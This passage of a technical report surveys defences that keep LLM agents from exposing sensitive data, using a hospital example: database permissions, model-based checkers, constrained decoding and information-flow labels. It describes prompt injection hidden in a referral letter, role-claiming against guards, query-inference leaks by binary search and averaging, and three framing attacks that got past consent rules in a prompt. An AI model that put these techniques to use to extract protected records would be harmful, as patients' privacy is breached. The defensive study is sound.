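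More detailed rules produce more errors. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) used policies that allow some columns only in calculations such as averages and others only as search conditions. Under such a rule, an administrator could see the average age on a ward but not one patient's age. With these rules in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 broke them in 20.4% of queries on one benchmark and 17.8% on another. When ordinary code reported each violation to the model and allowed up to three retries, the rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0%.

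Miyamoto and colleagues also retested the two-step design with small open-weight models. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, the design reduced violations on the first benchmark from 30.7% to 13.0%, but it also reduced the share of requests that received a safe query from 50% to 28%. The same model wrote and checked the queries, and it tended to miss violations it had introduced. Their own method, constrained decoding, prevents a model from writing a forbidden column name.

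Hiding forbidden columns from the model can increase violations. When Fei and colleagues left these columns out of the database description, GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. In about two-thirds of the additional cases, the model used permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. At the hospital, an administrator who asked for a diagnosis might receive the name of a billed treatment, presented as the diagnosis. In most of the other additional cases, the model correctly guessed the names of hidden columns.

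Models are now better reviewers than writers. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on the same action with and without valid permission, such as a refund before and after someone withdrew the authority to issue it. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, judged all 160 cases correctly when it could reason first. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, it wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

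Other reviewers did much worse. Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the same 448 forbidden requests. Qwen3Guard, a content-safety model newer than Llama Guard, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions among the 160 cases, so age alone doesn't explain Llama Guard's failure in 2024.

Adding another reviewer can make enforcement worse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, placed after Qwen3.5-27B, blocked Qwen's one wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen had allowed.

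Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent successes were technical failures. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its decision, no forbidden action got through, but in 58 of 80 forbidden cases the system blocked the action only because it couldn't read the model's reply. Because of the same fault, only 10 of 80 lawful actions could proceed, a problem a hospital would have missed if it counted only blocked requests. Forcing the model to use a valid format raised that number to 71 and still let no forbidden action through.

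### What a model adds, and what can mislead it

The strongest reason to use a model is that some decisions depend on meaning. The hospital's rules let a nurse read a patient's address when arranging a home visit, but not when listing abnormal results. The system can tell from her login that she is a nurse, but it has to infer her task from what she writes. A model can do this by comparing her words with the list of tasks. It can also detect an identity number in a free-text note, or interpret a rule that nobody has yet translated into columns.

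The benchmarks offer little evidence about this kind of judgement. EICU-AC and the datasets from Klisura and colleagues mostly test whether a role may read certain columns. Code can answer that by comparing two lists, which is how the researchers produced the correct labels. Klisura and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on organisational rules with several interacting conditions, where it had to decide whether a request deserved full, partial or no access. It did badly. Averaged over the three answers, the two-step system's F1 was 0.379 on easy cases and 0.253 on hard ones. Newer models would probably do better, but the result suggests that a model that reads permissions well may still judge complicated requests badly.

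Attackers can also target the checker. EICU-AC contains no users who lie about their role or try to argue with the guard, so its results don't measure resistance to persuasion. GuardAgent prompts its model to find the user's role in the agent's input, which also contains the user's question, so an administrator could claim in the question to be a physician. Taking the role from the login prevents this, but hidden instructions in a referral letter could still reach the checker through the agent's log.

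A verifier that receives only the SQL query and the policy is harder to manipulate, because the attacker can reach it only through the query. But it can't evaluate the purpose of a request, because its input doesn't include the user's reason for wanting the data. Adding the user's message fixes this but also lets the attacker address the verifier directly, however the prompt is designed.

Model-based guards can also be slow. GuardAgent took about as long as EHRAgent took to answer the question. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared a similar guard, AGrail, with a smaller model trained only to check tool calls. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and was considerably less accurate across general tasks.

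### When to accept a model-based check

A builder should accept a model-based check for decisions that ordinary code can't make, provided that the model can only narrow access. Code should first apply the limit for the user's role, and the model can then deny requests within that limit. If a nurse gets past the model's check by claiming that she is planning a home visit, she can see an address, which nurses are sometimes allowed to see, but she still can't see a diagnosis because it is outside her role's limit.

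*AgentGuard* (2026) describes an access-control system that combines fixed rules, model-assisted checks and manual verification. In the hospital, a fixed rule would reject an administrator's request for a diagnosis. A model would check whether a nurse's request fits the task she describes, and the data steward would decide the unclear cases.

The check must run before the query, and the host must block the query if the model's reply is missing or unreadable. Rules in the agent's own prompt are still useful, because an agent that knows the policy can choose a permitted query or explain a refusal, but they shouldn't count as enforcement. Zhang and colleagues found that a privacy instruction reduced over-reading but didn't stop it.

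To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 0.1% of forbidden requests, the hospital would also need to test it on about 3,000 representative forbidden requests with no misses. After any change to the model or prompt, the hospital should compare results request by request. Jing and colleagues found that changing the review format usually restored some lawful requests but blocked others that had previously gone through, so the overall results could improve while one group of staff had a new problem.

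A language model should not be the only barrier protecting fields whose exposure can't be undone, such as diagnoses and identity numbers. It may be acceptable as the only check on a ward's meal schedule, where a mistake does little harm and staff can correct it.

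## Enforcing field rules in the database and the tool

Databases can limit which columns and rows an account may read, so the hospital can enforce most of its table of permitted fields without a language model. A query for a forbidden field then fails before any data enters the model's context.

### Permissions on columns and rows

Suppose a nurse asks for today's abnormal results on her ward. The hospital keeps results in a table called `lab_results`, where each row also contains the patient's diagnosis and identity number. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the hospital's database team could set the limits like this:

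```sql
GRANT SELECT (patient_name, ward, test, value, abnormal, taken_at)
  ON lab_results TO nurse;
GRANT SELECT (login, ward) ON staff TO nurse;

ALTER TABLE lab_results ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY nurse_today ON lab_results
  FOR SELECT TO nurse
  USING (taken_at >= current_date
    AND ward = (SELECT s.ward FROM staff s
                WHERE s.login = current_user));
```

The first command lists the columns that nurses may read. The policy at the end limits the rows to today's results from the nurse's ward. `current_user` is the account that runs the query. PostgreSQL evaluates the policy with the nurse's rights, so the second command lets her account look up her ward.

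PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives a similar example, in which ordinary users may read every column of a table except the one with passwords. When a user requests all the columns, PostgreSQL rejects the whole query. An agent that requested every field with an asterisk, a mistake the PrivacyPeek benchmark tested for, would get an error and have to name the fields it wanted.

Row policies leave out forbidden rows without warning. If the nurse asks whether a patient has had abnormal results this week, the agent gets only today's results and may wrongly answer no. The tool's output should therefore include the ward and dates it covers.

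Several mistakes can switch these limits off. The column list has no effect if nurses already have permission to read the whole table. A table's owner normally bypasses row policies, and a superuser always does, so the agent must not connect through the account that created the tables. If the team writes a policy but forgets to enable row security, PostgreSQL ignores the policy. Enabling row security but forgetting the policy is safer, because users see no rows. When two ordinary policies apply, a row needs to satisfy only one of them, so adding a policy can widen access. A limit that must always hold needs to be what PostgreSQL calls a "restrictive" policy.

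Even with these pitfalls, the database is a better place for row rules than the prompt. In a small test on five databases, Fei and colleagues put row rules in the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder broke the rules in 50.3% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them in 2.8% but wrongly refused another 9.9%.

### Views and tools for a single task

Column permissions apply to a whole role, so a nurse who may read addresses for home visits can also read them when she lists abnormal results. The database team can separate the two tasks with views, which are saved queries that users can read like tables. One view would return names and today's results, and another would return names and addresses. Nurses would get access to the views but not the tables behind them.

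PostgreSQL normally reads a view's underlying tables with the rights of the view's owner, who may be exempt from the row policies. Each view therefore needs its own filter for ward and date. If the agent can write its own queries against the view, the team should also mark the view as a "security barrier". Otherwise, a condition in the agent's query may run on rows that the view is supposed to hide.

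A fixed tool narrows access further. The agent supplies a ward, and ordinary code runs a query that the hospital's programmers wrote in advance. The agent can't use the tool to request a diagnosis because the tool has no argument for one. The tool should build its reply from a list of permitted fields, because a tool that deletes forbidden fields from a full record will return any new column that nobody has added to the deletion list.

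The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a view or tool for every recurring task. They won't cover a physician's unusual question, so the hospital may also need a general query tool that relies on the role's column permissions to restrict fields. None of these controls can find sensitive data in free-text notes, so the safest default is to withhold the notes unless the task needs them.

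### Why masking is weaker

Masking returns a column with altered values. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* describes how SQL Server can replace text with Xs, numbers with zero or a random value, and dates with 1 January 1900. The stored data stay the same, and many existing applications need no changes.

Masked values can mislead an agent. A physician who sees "XXXX" knows that something is missing, but an agent that reads a potassium level masked as 0 or as a plausible random number could report that number as a real result.

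Users can also infer some masked values from the rows a query returns. MadhumitaTripathyMSFT (2026), in *Dynamic Data Masking*, a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, explains that the database still compares the real values when it filters rows. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user who cannot see salaries asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001. The result shows two names, each with a salary of 0, so the user learns that both earn about 100,000.

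Nixon (2026) writes on a Microsoft developer blog that applications cannot bypass masking. This is true of the displayed value, but Microsoft recommends masking for predefined queries and warns that people who write their own queries can work out the hidden data. An agent that writes SQL can do the same. Masking is more useful when a task needs only part of a value. Nixon's example shows the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which could help an administrator confirm that she has the right patient.

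### Whose identity the query runs under

All these permissions depend on the account that runs the query. Many assistants use one service account for all users. At the hospital, that account would need to read diagnoses because physicians need them, so the database would also return a diagnosis to an administrator who had persuaded the agent to request it. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that a user with fewer permissions can direct.

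Oracle's *Deep Data Security* states that agents often connect through highly privileged accounts and that this increases the damage from prompt injection. Oracle's main recommendation, which also works with other companies' databases, is to base an agent's access on the privileges of the user who invoked it. In the product Oracle sells for this purpose, a token carries the user's identity to the database, which applies that user's limits on rows, columns and individual cells. An Oracle guide for developers says that even if a jailbroken model requests an entire table, the result should "still come back filtered for the operator."

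With PostgreSQL, the hospital could give each staff member a database account and have the host connect through it. The host could instead connect through a shared account and switch to the user's role before each query. This needs fewer connections, but it is safe only if the agent cannot run its own SQL, because SQL includes commands for changing roles. In both designs, the host must again take the user's identity from the login.

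Passing on the user's identity doesn't help against a malicious referral letter in a physician's session. The agent therefore needs limits of its own, and a query should run only if both the user and the agent have permission. A physician could then still look up an address in the ordinary record system, but not through the potassium tool. An agent that works without a user, such as one that checks results overnight, needs a separate account that can read only what its job requires.

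### Restricting a query while the model writes it

Ordinary column permissions don't distinguish between ways of using a column. In PostgreSQL, a hospital administrator who cannot read treatment costs also cannot calculate their average, even if the hospital is willing to let her see it. Miyamoto and colleagues define four policies that depend on how a query uses each column.

| Policy | Display, group or sort | Join tables | Filter rows | Count, sum or average |
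|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aggregate only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No | No |

The hospital could make treatment cost "aggregate only" and an internal patient number "condition only". A query could then use the number to match laboratory results with wards, but not display it. Sorting counts as display, which makes sense because a list in order of cost reveals whose treatment cost the most. The permitted calculations exclude the minimum and maximum, which would each show one patient's cost.

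These distinctions allow many more questions. In the researchers' adaptation of Spider, 66.2% of the reference queries complied with the four policies, compared with 36.8% if every column had to be either public or hidden. For BIRD, the shares were 53.7% and 11.9%.

The PCC-SQL system enforces the policies by constrained decoding. A language model writes a query one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. PCC-SQL determines from the unfinished query whether the next column would be displayed, joined, filtered on or aggregated. It then sets the score of every forbidden column name to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses the request.

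The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on 1,034 questions from the adapted Spider collection. IterGen lets the model write a forbidden name and then goes back to replace it.

| Method | Requests with a forbidden query | Requests with a compliant query | Permitted questions answered correctly | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 30.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% | 525 |
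| Up to three retries | 0.4% | 50.2% | 59.1% | 740 |
| Two-step verification | 13.0% | 28.1% | 34.5% | 990 |
| IterGen | 2.3% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 539 |
| PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.7% | 47.2% | 521 |

PCC-SQL produced no forbidden queries with any of the three models tested on three benchmarks. Its design ensures this as long as the code correctly identifies how the query uses each column. On the Spider examples from Klisura and colleagues, two-step verification let through between 0.5% and 28.8%, depending on the model. PCC-SQL doesn't support some of the more complex kinds of SQL, which appeared in about 7% to 8% of the reference queries.

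The share of compliant queries overstates how useful PCC-SQL is. A query counts as compliant if it obeys the policy and runs, even if it answers a different question. Qwen 7B with PCC-SQL wrote compliant queries for about 609 of the 684 permitted questions, but only 323 returned the right result. With the policy in the prompt, the same model got 402 right. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 231 right results to 330 with PCC-SQL, so the effect on accuracy depends on the model.

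PCC-SQL also returned a compliant query for 88% of the requests whose natural answer would have broken the policy. For example, it might give an average salary when the user asked for one person's. Miyamoto and colleagues didn't measure how often these substitutes were useful. At the hospital, the host would have to tell an administrator that the figure was a ward average, or she could mistake it for the patient's bill.

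Constrained decoding requires control over the model's token scores, so the researchers could not use it with Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 with retries answered 76.9% of the permitted questions correctly, and the code that detected its few remaining violations could also have blocked those queries from running. A hospital that uses a commercial model therefore seems better off checking the finished query in code and retrying. Database permissions should still apply, since a query may reach the database without passing through that check.

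### What permitted queries can still reveal

Suppose administrators are allowed to see average treatment costs but not individual ones. An administrator asks for the average cost for ten patients and gets 4,200. She then leaves out one patient, asks again, and gets 4,000. The total is 42,000 for the ten patients and 36,000 for the nine, so the omitted patient's treatment cost 6,000. In general, if *n* patients average *A* and all but one of them average *B*, the remaining patient's value is *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

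Both queries comply with the "aggregate only" policy, and Miyamoto and colleagues state that their method doesn't address leaks across several queries. A minimum group size of five wouldn't help, because both groups are large enough. The database could refuse a query whose group differs from an earlier one by only a few patients, but it would have to keep a history of queries and would block some legitimate comparisons. The history would have to cover all users, because two administrators could each run one of the queries.

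Another defence is to offer only fixed statistics, such as one average per ward per month. This prevents users from choosing groups that differ by one patient, but also rules out many useful questions. Successive averages can still reveal something about a patient who is the only one to join or leave the group.

The database can also add random error to each average, an approach that differential privacy formalizes. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, the ward average is typically off by about 2%. The administrator's estimate for the tenth patient then has a standard deviation of 100 × √(10² + 9²), or about 1,345. She can still tell that the patient was probably expensive. If she could repeat the queries with fresh errors, she could average the errors out, so the database must reuse its first answer or limit the number of queries.

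The second leak comes from filters. Suppose a hidden value is a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, and the user can ask whether it is above a chosen number. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves the possibilities each time, so 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the value (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A nine-digit identity number takes 30. An agent can run that many queries in seconds, and the method works on masked columns and on columns with the "condition only" policy.

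PostgreSQL's column permissions prevent this by also forbidding filters on a hidden column, but then administrators can't find a patient by identity number. A fixed tool can restore that lookup by accepting only a complete number and returning only a match or no match. Someone guessing a number below 1,048,576 would then need about 524,000 attempts on average instead of 20.

Exact matching doesn't protect a diagnosis, because a user who suspects a particular one can confirm it with a single question. Administrators should therefore not be able to filter by diagnosis at all. For other fields, a limit on queries only delays the attacker, so at five a day, 20 answers take four days. The hospital has a chance to notice the pattern in that time if it logs queries and someone reviews the log. Microsoft recommends auditing wherever users can write their own queries.

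Write access creates another leak. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, checks for duplicate keys ignore row policies, so a user who can add patients could enter an identity number and learn from the error message that the patient is already registered. An agent that only answers questions should have a read-only account, which avoids this.

### Selecting the data before an outsider asks

Sometimes an agent has to talk to someone outside the organisation. Suppose the hospital assistant arranges a home visit with a care company. The company needs the patient's address, but it might also claim an emergency and ask for the diagnosis.

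Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, propose selecting the data before the conversation with an outside party begins. One language model, the minimiser, receives the user's task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction, and selects the data the task requires. A second model talks to the outside party but receives only that selection. The outside party's messages never reach the minimiser, so an outside party that invents an emergency can extract at most the data already selected. If the outside party has a good reason to need more, the system asks the user.

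The researchers compared this design with an ordinary agent that had all the user's data in its prompt. They tested both with 20 invented people, on tasks such as booking a restaurant table or answering a doctor's questions before an appointment. In the attacks, the outside party added a pretext to its question. The table shows results for the easier part of the test, with the ordinary agent's figure first and AirGapAgent's second.

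| Model | Private data withheld, no attack | Private data withheld under attack | Needed data shared, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% / 97.2% | 45.2% / 96.7% | 98.9% / 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% / 97.6% | 37.6% / 92.0% | 74.1% / 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% / 97.0% | 31.4% / 86.8% | 79.6% / 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% / 95.7% | 34.8% / 90.9% | 87.1% / 83.2% |

AirGapAgent withheld far more data under attack than the ordinary agent did with every model. It still leaked some because the minimiser sometimes released a field the task didn't need, which the outsider could then extract. With Gemini Ultra, it also failed to share about 11% of the data the task needed, compared with 1% for the ordinary agent. Gemini Ultra had helped determine which data were appropriate to share, which probably favoured the agents built on it.

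Withholding a field doesn't always keep it secret. On the full test, AirGapAgent withheld 84.2% of private data under attack when Gemini Ultra answered in its own words, compared with 93.2% on multiple-choice questions. One reason is that a model can sometimes guess a missing fact from another field, such as a person's gender from an email address.

The design also depends on a precise task description. When the researchers told the system only the general area, such as health care, the share of private data withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though the outsider used no pretext. The hospital should therefore give the minimiser a specific task, such as "arrange a home visit on Friday", rather than "help with this patient's care".

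The models tested are old, and each test consisted of one question and one answer. Newer models may recognise more pretexts, but AirGapAgent's main advantage is that the talking model doesn't have the rest of the data. The hospital could improve on it by giving the minimiser only the names of the fields and having ordinary code fetch the selected values, so that no model reads the whole record. For recurring tasks, the table of permitted fields can replace the minimiser.

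*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea in a framework called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never talks to outsiders. For each task, a minimiser passes selected data to a temporary agent. The system deletes this agent afterwards so that an injected instruction can't carry over to the next task. Other components check messages to and from outside services and filter the temporary agent's results.

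AgentSandbox also adjusts its data-sharing policy based on how well tasks turn out. This saves people from writing every rule, but it may weaken the separation that made AirGapAgent effective. An outside service that made tasks fail until it received more data might lead the system to share more.

### Passwords and keys in files

A coding agent's sensitive fields are often passwords and access keys in ordinary files, where column permissions don't apply. The agent can also run any program on the machine, so a check on the proposed tool call may miss what the program does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example of a tool that checks a software patch as advertised but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords, even though both the call and its result look normal.

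AgentBouncer intercepts and checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, before they take effect. A list of 60 rules allows routine actions, such as reading shared software libraries. If neither a rule nor an earlier decision covers a request, a language model decides whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it. A separate proxy shows the model the address and content of web requests.

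This arrangement keeps the cost manageable because the model had to judge only about eight of the roughly 28,000 requests in a typical task. Even so, the average time per task increased from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost rose by 38%.

Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, each delivered in four ways: an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a poisoned code repository. The table shows the results for all 340 attacks and for 85 coding tasks without an attack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and AgentBouncer used the same model for its decisions.

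| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for tool calls) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard on every tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift (compares tool calls with a plan) | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel (stops a program after a harmful action) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer with fixed rules only | 0% | 8.2% |
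| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

AgentBouncer offered the best combination of security and usefulness. Small differences in the last column mean little, since one task is worth 1.2 percentage points. AgentSentinel detected many of the same dangers but acted too late. In 24 attacks, it stopped the program but the full damage still occurred.

With fixed rules alone, AgentBouncer blocked every attack but also most of the coding agent's work, because the agent's needs are hard to predict. Fixed rules are much better suited to a hospital assistant that answers recurring questions.

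AgentBouncer protects secrets mainly by preventing the agent from sending them out. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent may read sensitive files. Most of the 36 successful attacks only completed a step that didn't look harmful by itself, such as reading one of those files. In one group of attacks, a program tried to read a security configuration file and send it to an outside server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions and blocked the sending in all four.

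AgentBouncer's operators can keep a secret out of the context by adding rules that forbid access to particular files. These rules override the ones that allow access. The default list includes none, partly because the researchers didn't want to tailor the system to their own attacks. An organisation that knows where its passwords are stored should forbid access to those files or keep the passwords off the agent's machine.

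## Checking where permitted data is sent

A physician asks the hospital assistant to compare a new referral letter with the patient's diagnosis. She is allowed to read both, so the database's column permissions allow the queries. But the letter contains a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to email the diagnosis to an outside address. Withholding the diagnosis would make her task impossible, so the hospital needs to check the email itself, based on where its data came from and who may receive it.

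### Labels that follow the data

An information-flow label records who may read a piece of data or whether its source is trusted. Code attaches the label when a tool returns the data and carries it along as the agent uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which uses both kinds of label.

One label lists the permitted readers. If the people in set *A* may read one document and those in set *B* another, only people in both sets (*A* ∩ *B*) may read text derived from the two. The other label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a result is trusted only if everything that went into it is. "Trusted" means only that an attacker could not have tampered with the source, so a trusted laboratory value can still be wrong.

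It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output. FIDES therefore gives each output the combined label of everything the model saw. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code can apply two rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data.
2. Data may leave only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

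Here is how the labels would change in the physician's session if a single model read everything.

| Step | Who may read the context | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The physician types her request | Anyone | Yes |
| The agent reads the diagnosis | Physician, ward nurse | Yes |
| The agent reads the letter, which its author may also read | Physician, ward nurse | No |
| The agent proposes an email to the outside address | Physician, ward nurse | No, so code blocks the email |

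The email breaks both rules because the agent proposed it after reading untrusted text, and the owner of the address isn't allowed to read the diagnosis. The rules apply whether or not anyone recognises the hidden instruction as an attack, so rewording it wouldn't help the attacker.

If the agent enforced only the second rule, the letter could still make it send unwanted mail to the ward nurse. If it enforced only the first, it could send a diagnosis to anyone, provided it had read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues treat that as the user's intention, which makes sense if a physician is consulting an outside specialist. A hospital that applied both rules to diagnoses would have to add the specialist to the permitted readers before the agent could send one.

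### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

These rules would also block legitimate work. If the physician asks the agent to email a summary of the letter to the ward nurse, the agent has to read the letter, and the first rule then blocks the email.

FIDES avoids this by storing the letter in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can use a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the letter and store the summary in another variable. The planner then calls the mail tool with the nurse's address and the name of that variable. Because the planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing the letter, FIDES treats both as trusted. The hospital can allow an untrusted message body as long as the nurse is permitted to read it.

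Some tasks depend on what the letter says, such as booking a scan if the letter recommends one. The second model can then be restricted to answering "yes" or "no", so it can't pass on a hidden instruction, although the letter's author can still influence the answer. The planner can also open the letter itself, but its context is untrusted from then on.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the models more strictly. As Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*, one model turns the user's request into program code and never sees the values the program handles. A second model interprets untrusted text but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and each tool's policy uses this record. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools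 return, whereas FIDES lets the planner look at the data and accept tighter limits afterwards.

In both systems, the letter can still mislead the model that reads it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. In a hospital, a summary that omitted an allergy could harm the patient even if no data went to the wrong person.

### What the rules cost in completed tasks

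Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, where attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. For GPT-4o, the table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
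| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Separating the models prevented most attacks, and the rules stopped the rest. But the researchers had marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted. The result shows that the code enforces correct labels, and a hospital would still have to label its own data correctly. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES with rules. One of their reasons for excluding an attack was that it changed only the text of an answer.

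FIDES with rules completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent under the same rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

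CaMeL has a similar drawback. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes both systems' AgentDojo results as strong, but reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

The FIDES guarantee covers data that the agent puts into a call, but an outsider can also learn from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the assistant books transport to a dialysis centre only for patients with kidney failure, a booking with only a name and a date still reveals the diagnosis to the transport company. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would essentially require forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once the agent could have read secret data.

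CaMeL tracks some of these choices, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. When a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL makes the variable's label stricter only if the change happens. For example, a program could set a marker to "yes" and then change it to "no" for patients without a certain diagnosis. For a patient with the diagnosis, the marker stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though its value reveals the diagnosis.

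The other gap is that the code around CaMeL's label checks retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used a proof checker to verify that its labels follow data through every program, including code that a model writes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts. The proofs cover only how labels spread, so a hospital that wrongly labelled a referral letter as trusted would still be exposed to any attack in it.

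### Asking for fewer approvals

Labels become stricter as an agent mixes data. If the agent compares patients on two wards, only staff who may read both sets of records may read the result. The agent then needs a person's approval to send even a harmless sentence based on the comparison to a nurse who may read only one ward's records.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based systems because it counts a blocked task as a failure but lets an unprotected agent act freely. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions, so the researchers measured how many tasks each agent completed without any approval, and how many approvals it needed across all the tasks it completed. The table gives their AgentDojo results for o3-mini.

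| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner which labels and rules apply, so that the planner can look for a permitted route in advance. Before opening a variable, the planner must also explain why it needs to. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

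Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. For an email that lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals, which saves time but makes more depend on a single decision. If a physician endorses a referral letter without noticing a hidden instruction, that instruction is trusted for every later call. The tests don't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any action caused by an injection.

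They deliberately left out a similar shortcut for secrecy. Whether someone may release private data depends on the situation, so the user still has to approve each call. For the hospital, endorsing the letter would make it easier for the agent to act but wouldn't add anyone to the diagnosis's permitted readers.

### Agents that remember earlier requests

An agent that saves information between requests can also save false information from an attacker and use it later. For example, the assistant might save a clinic's email address from a referral letter on Monday. On Tuesday, the physician asks it to send results to "the clinic from yesterday". If whoever wrote the letter gave a false address, the assistant could send the results to the attacker without following any hidden instruction.

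Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its labels. When a later request comes in, the planner receives only a description of the stored item, such as "clinic address from a letter". It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and code rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input. In the hospital, SPA would reject Tuesday's email because the stored address is still untrusted.

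SPA also catches some leaks through choices. It checks both outcomes of every condition in advance and adds the condition's label to each step that depends on that condition. For example, if the agent books transport only for patients with kidney failure, the booking inherits the diagnosis's label, and the check fails if the transport company is not allowed to read diagnoses.

In tests, these checks prevented few additional attacks, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped almost all of them, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0% and completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. When the researchers split the tasks into several requests, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack hardly tests cases where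 information becomes dangerous only in a later request.

They suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting requirements for each argument. The hospital could require an email's recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the body, as in the FIDES example.

### Rules the agent follows and rules that code imposes

The person making the request can also be the attacker. For example, a coordinator at a care company might ask the assistant to help complete a shared discharge plan, and use the plan to obtain a diagnosis.

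In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind against a detailed set of consent rules in an agent's prompt. Another team had refined the rules against earlier attacks, which now obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. Three new attacks did much better:

- Presenting the disclosure as joint work on a document obtained 52.2%.
- Asking the agent to correct a list, so that the entries it kept revealed the facts, obtained 75.6%.
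- Splitting the request and the disclosure between two channels obtained 43.8% (the paper's text also gives 38.5%).

The rules failed because they started only when a request for information arrived. The agent didn't classify these tasks as such requests, so it never reached the steps that required consent.

FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, uses code to intercept every outgoing message and document edit and look up the recipient. The code lets messages to approved recipients through. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records the agent has read. This model doesn't see the conversation, so the requester can't argue with it directly. With FlowSeal in place, the three attacks obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% of the sensitive items.

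The researchers also removed or changed parts of FlowSeal to see what each contributed. The table shows the results against the joint-work attack.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
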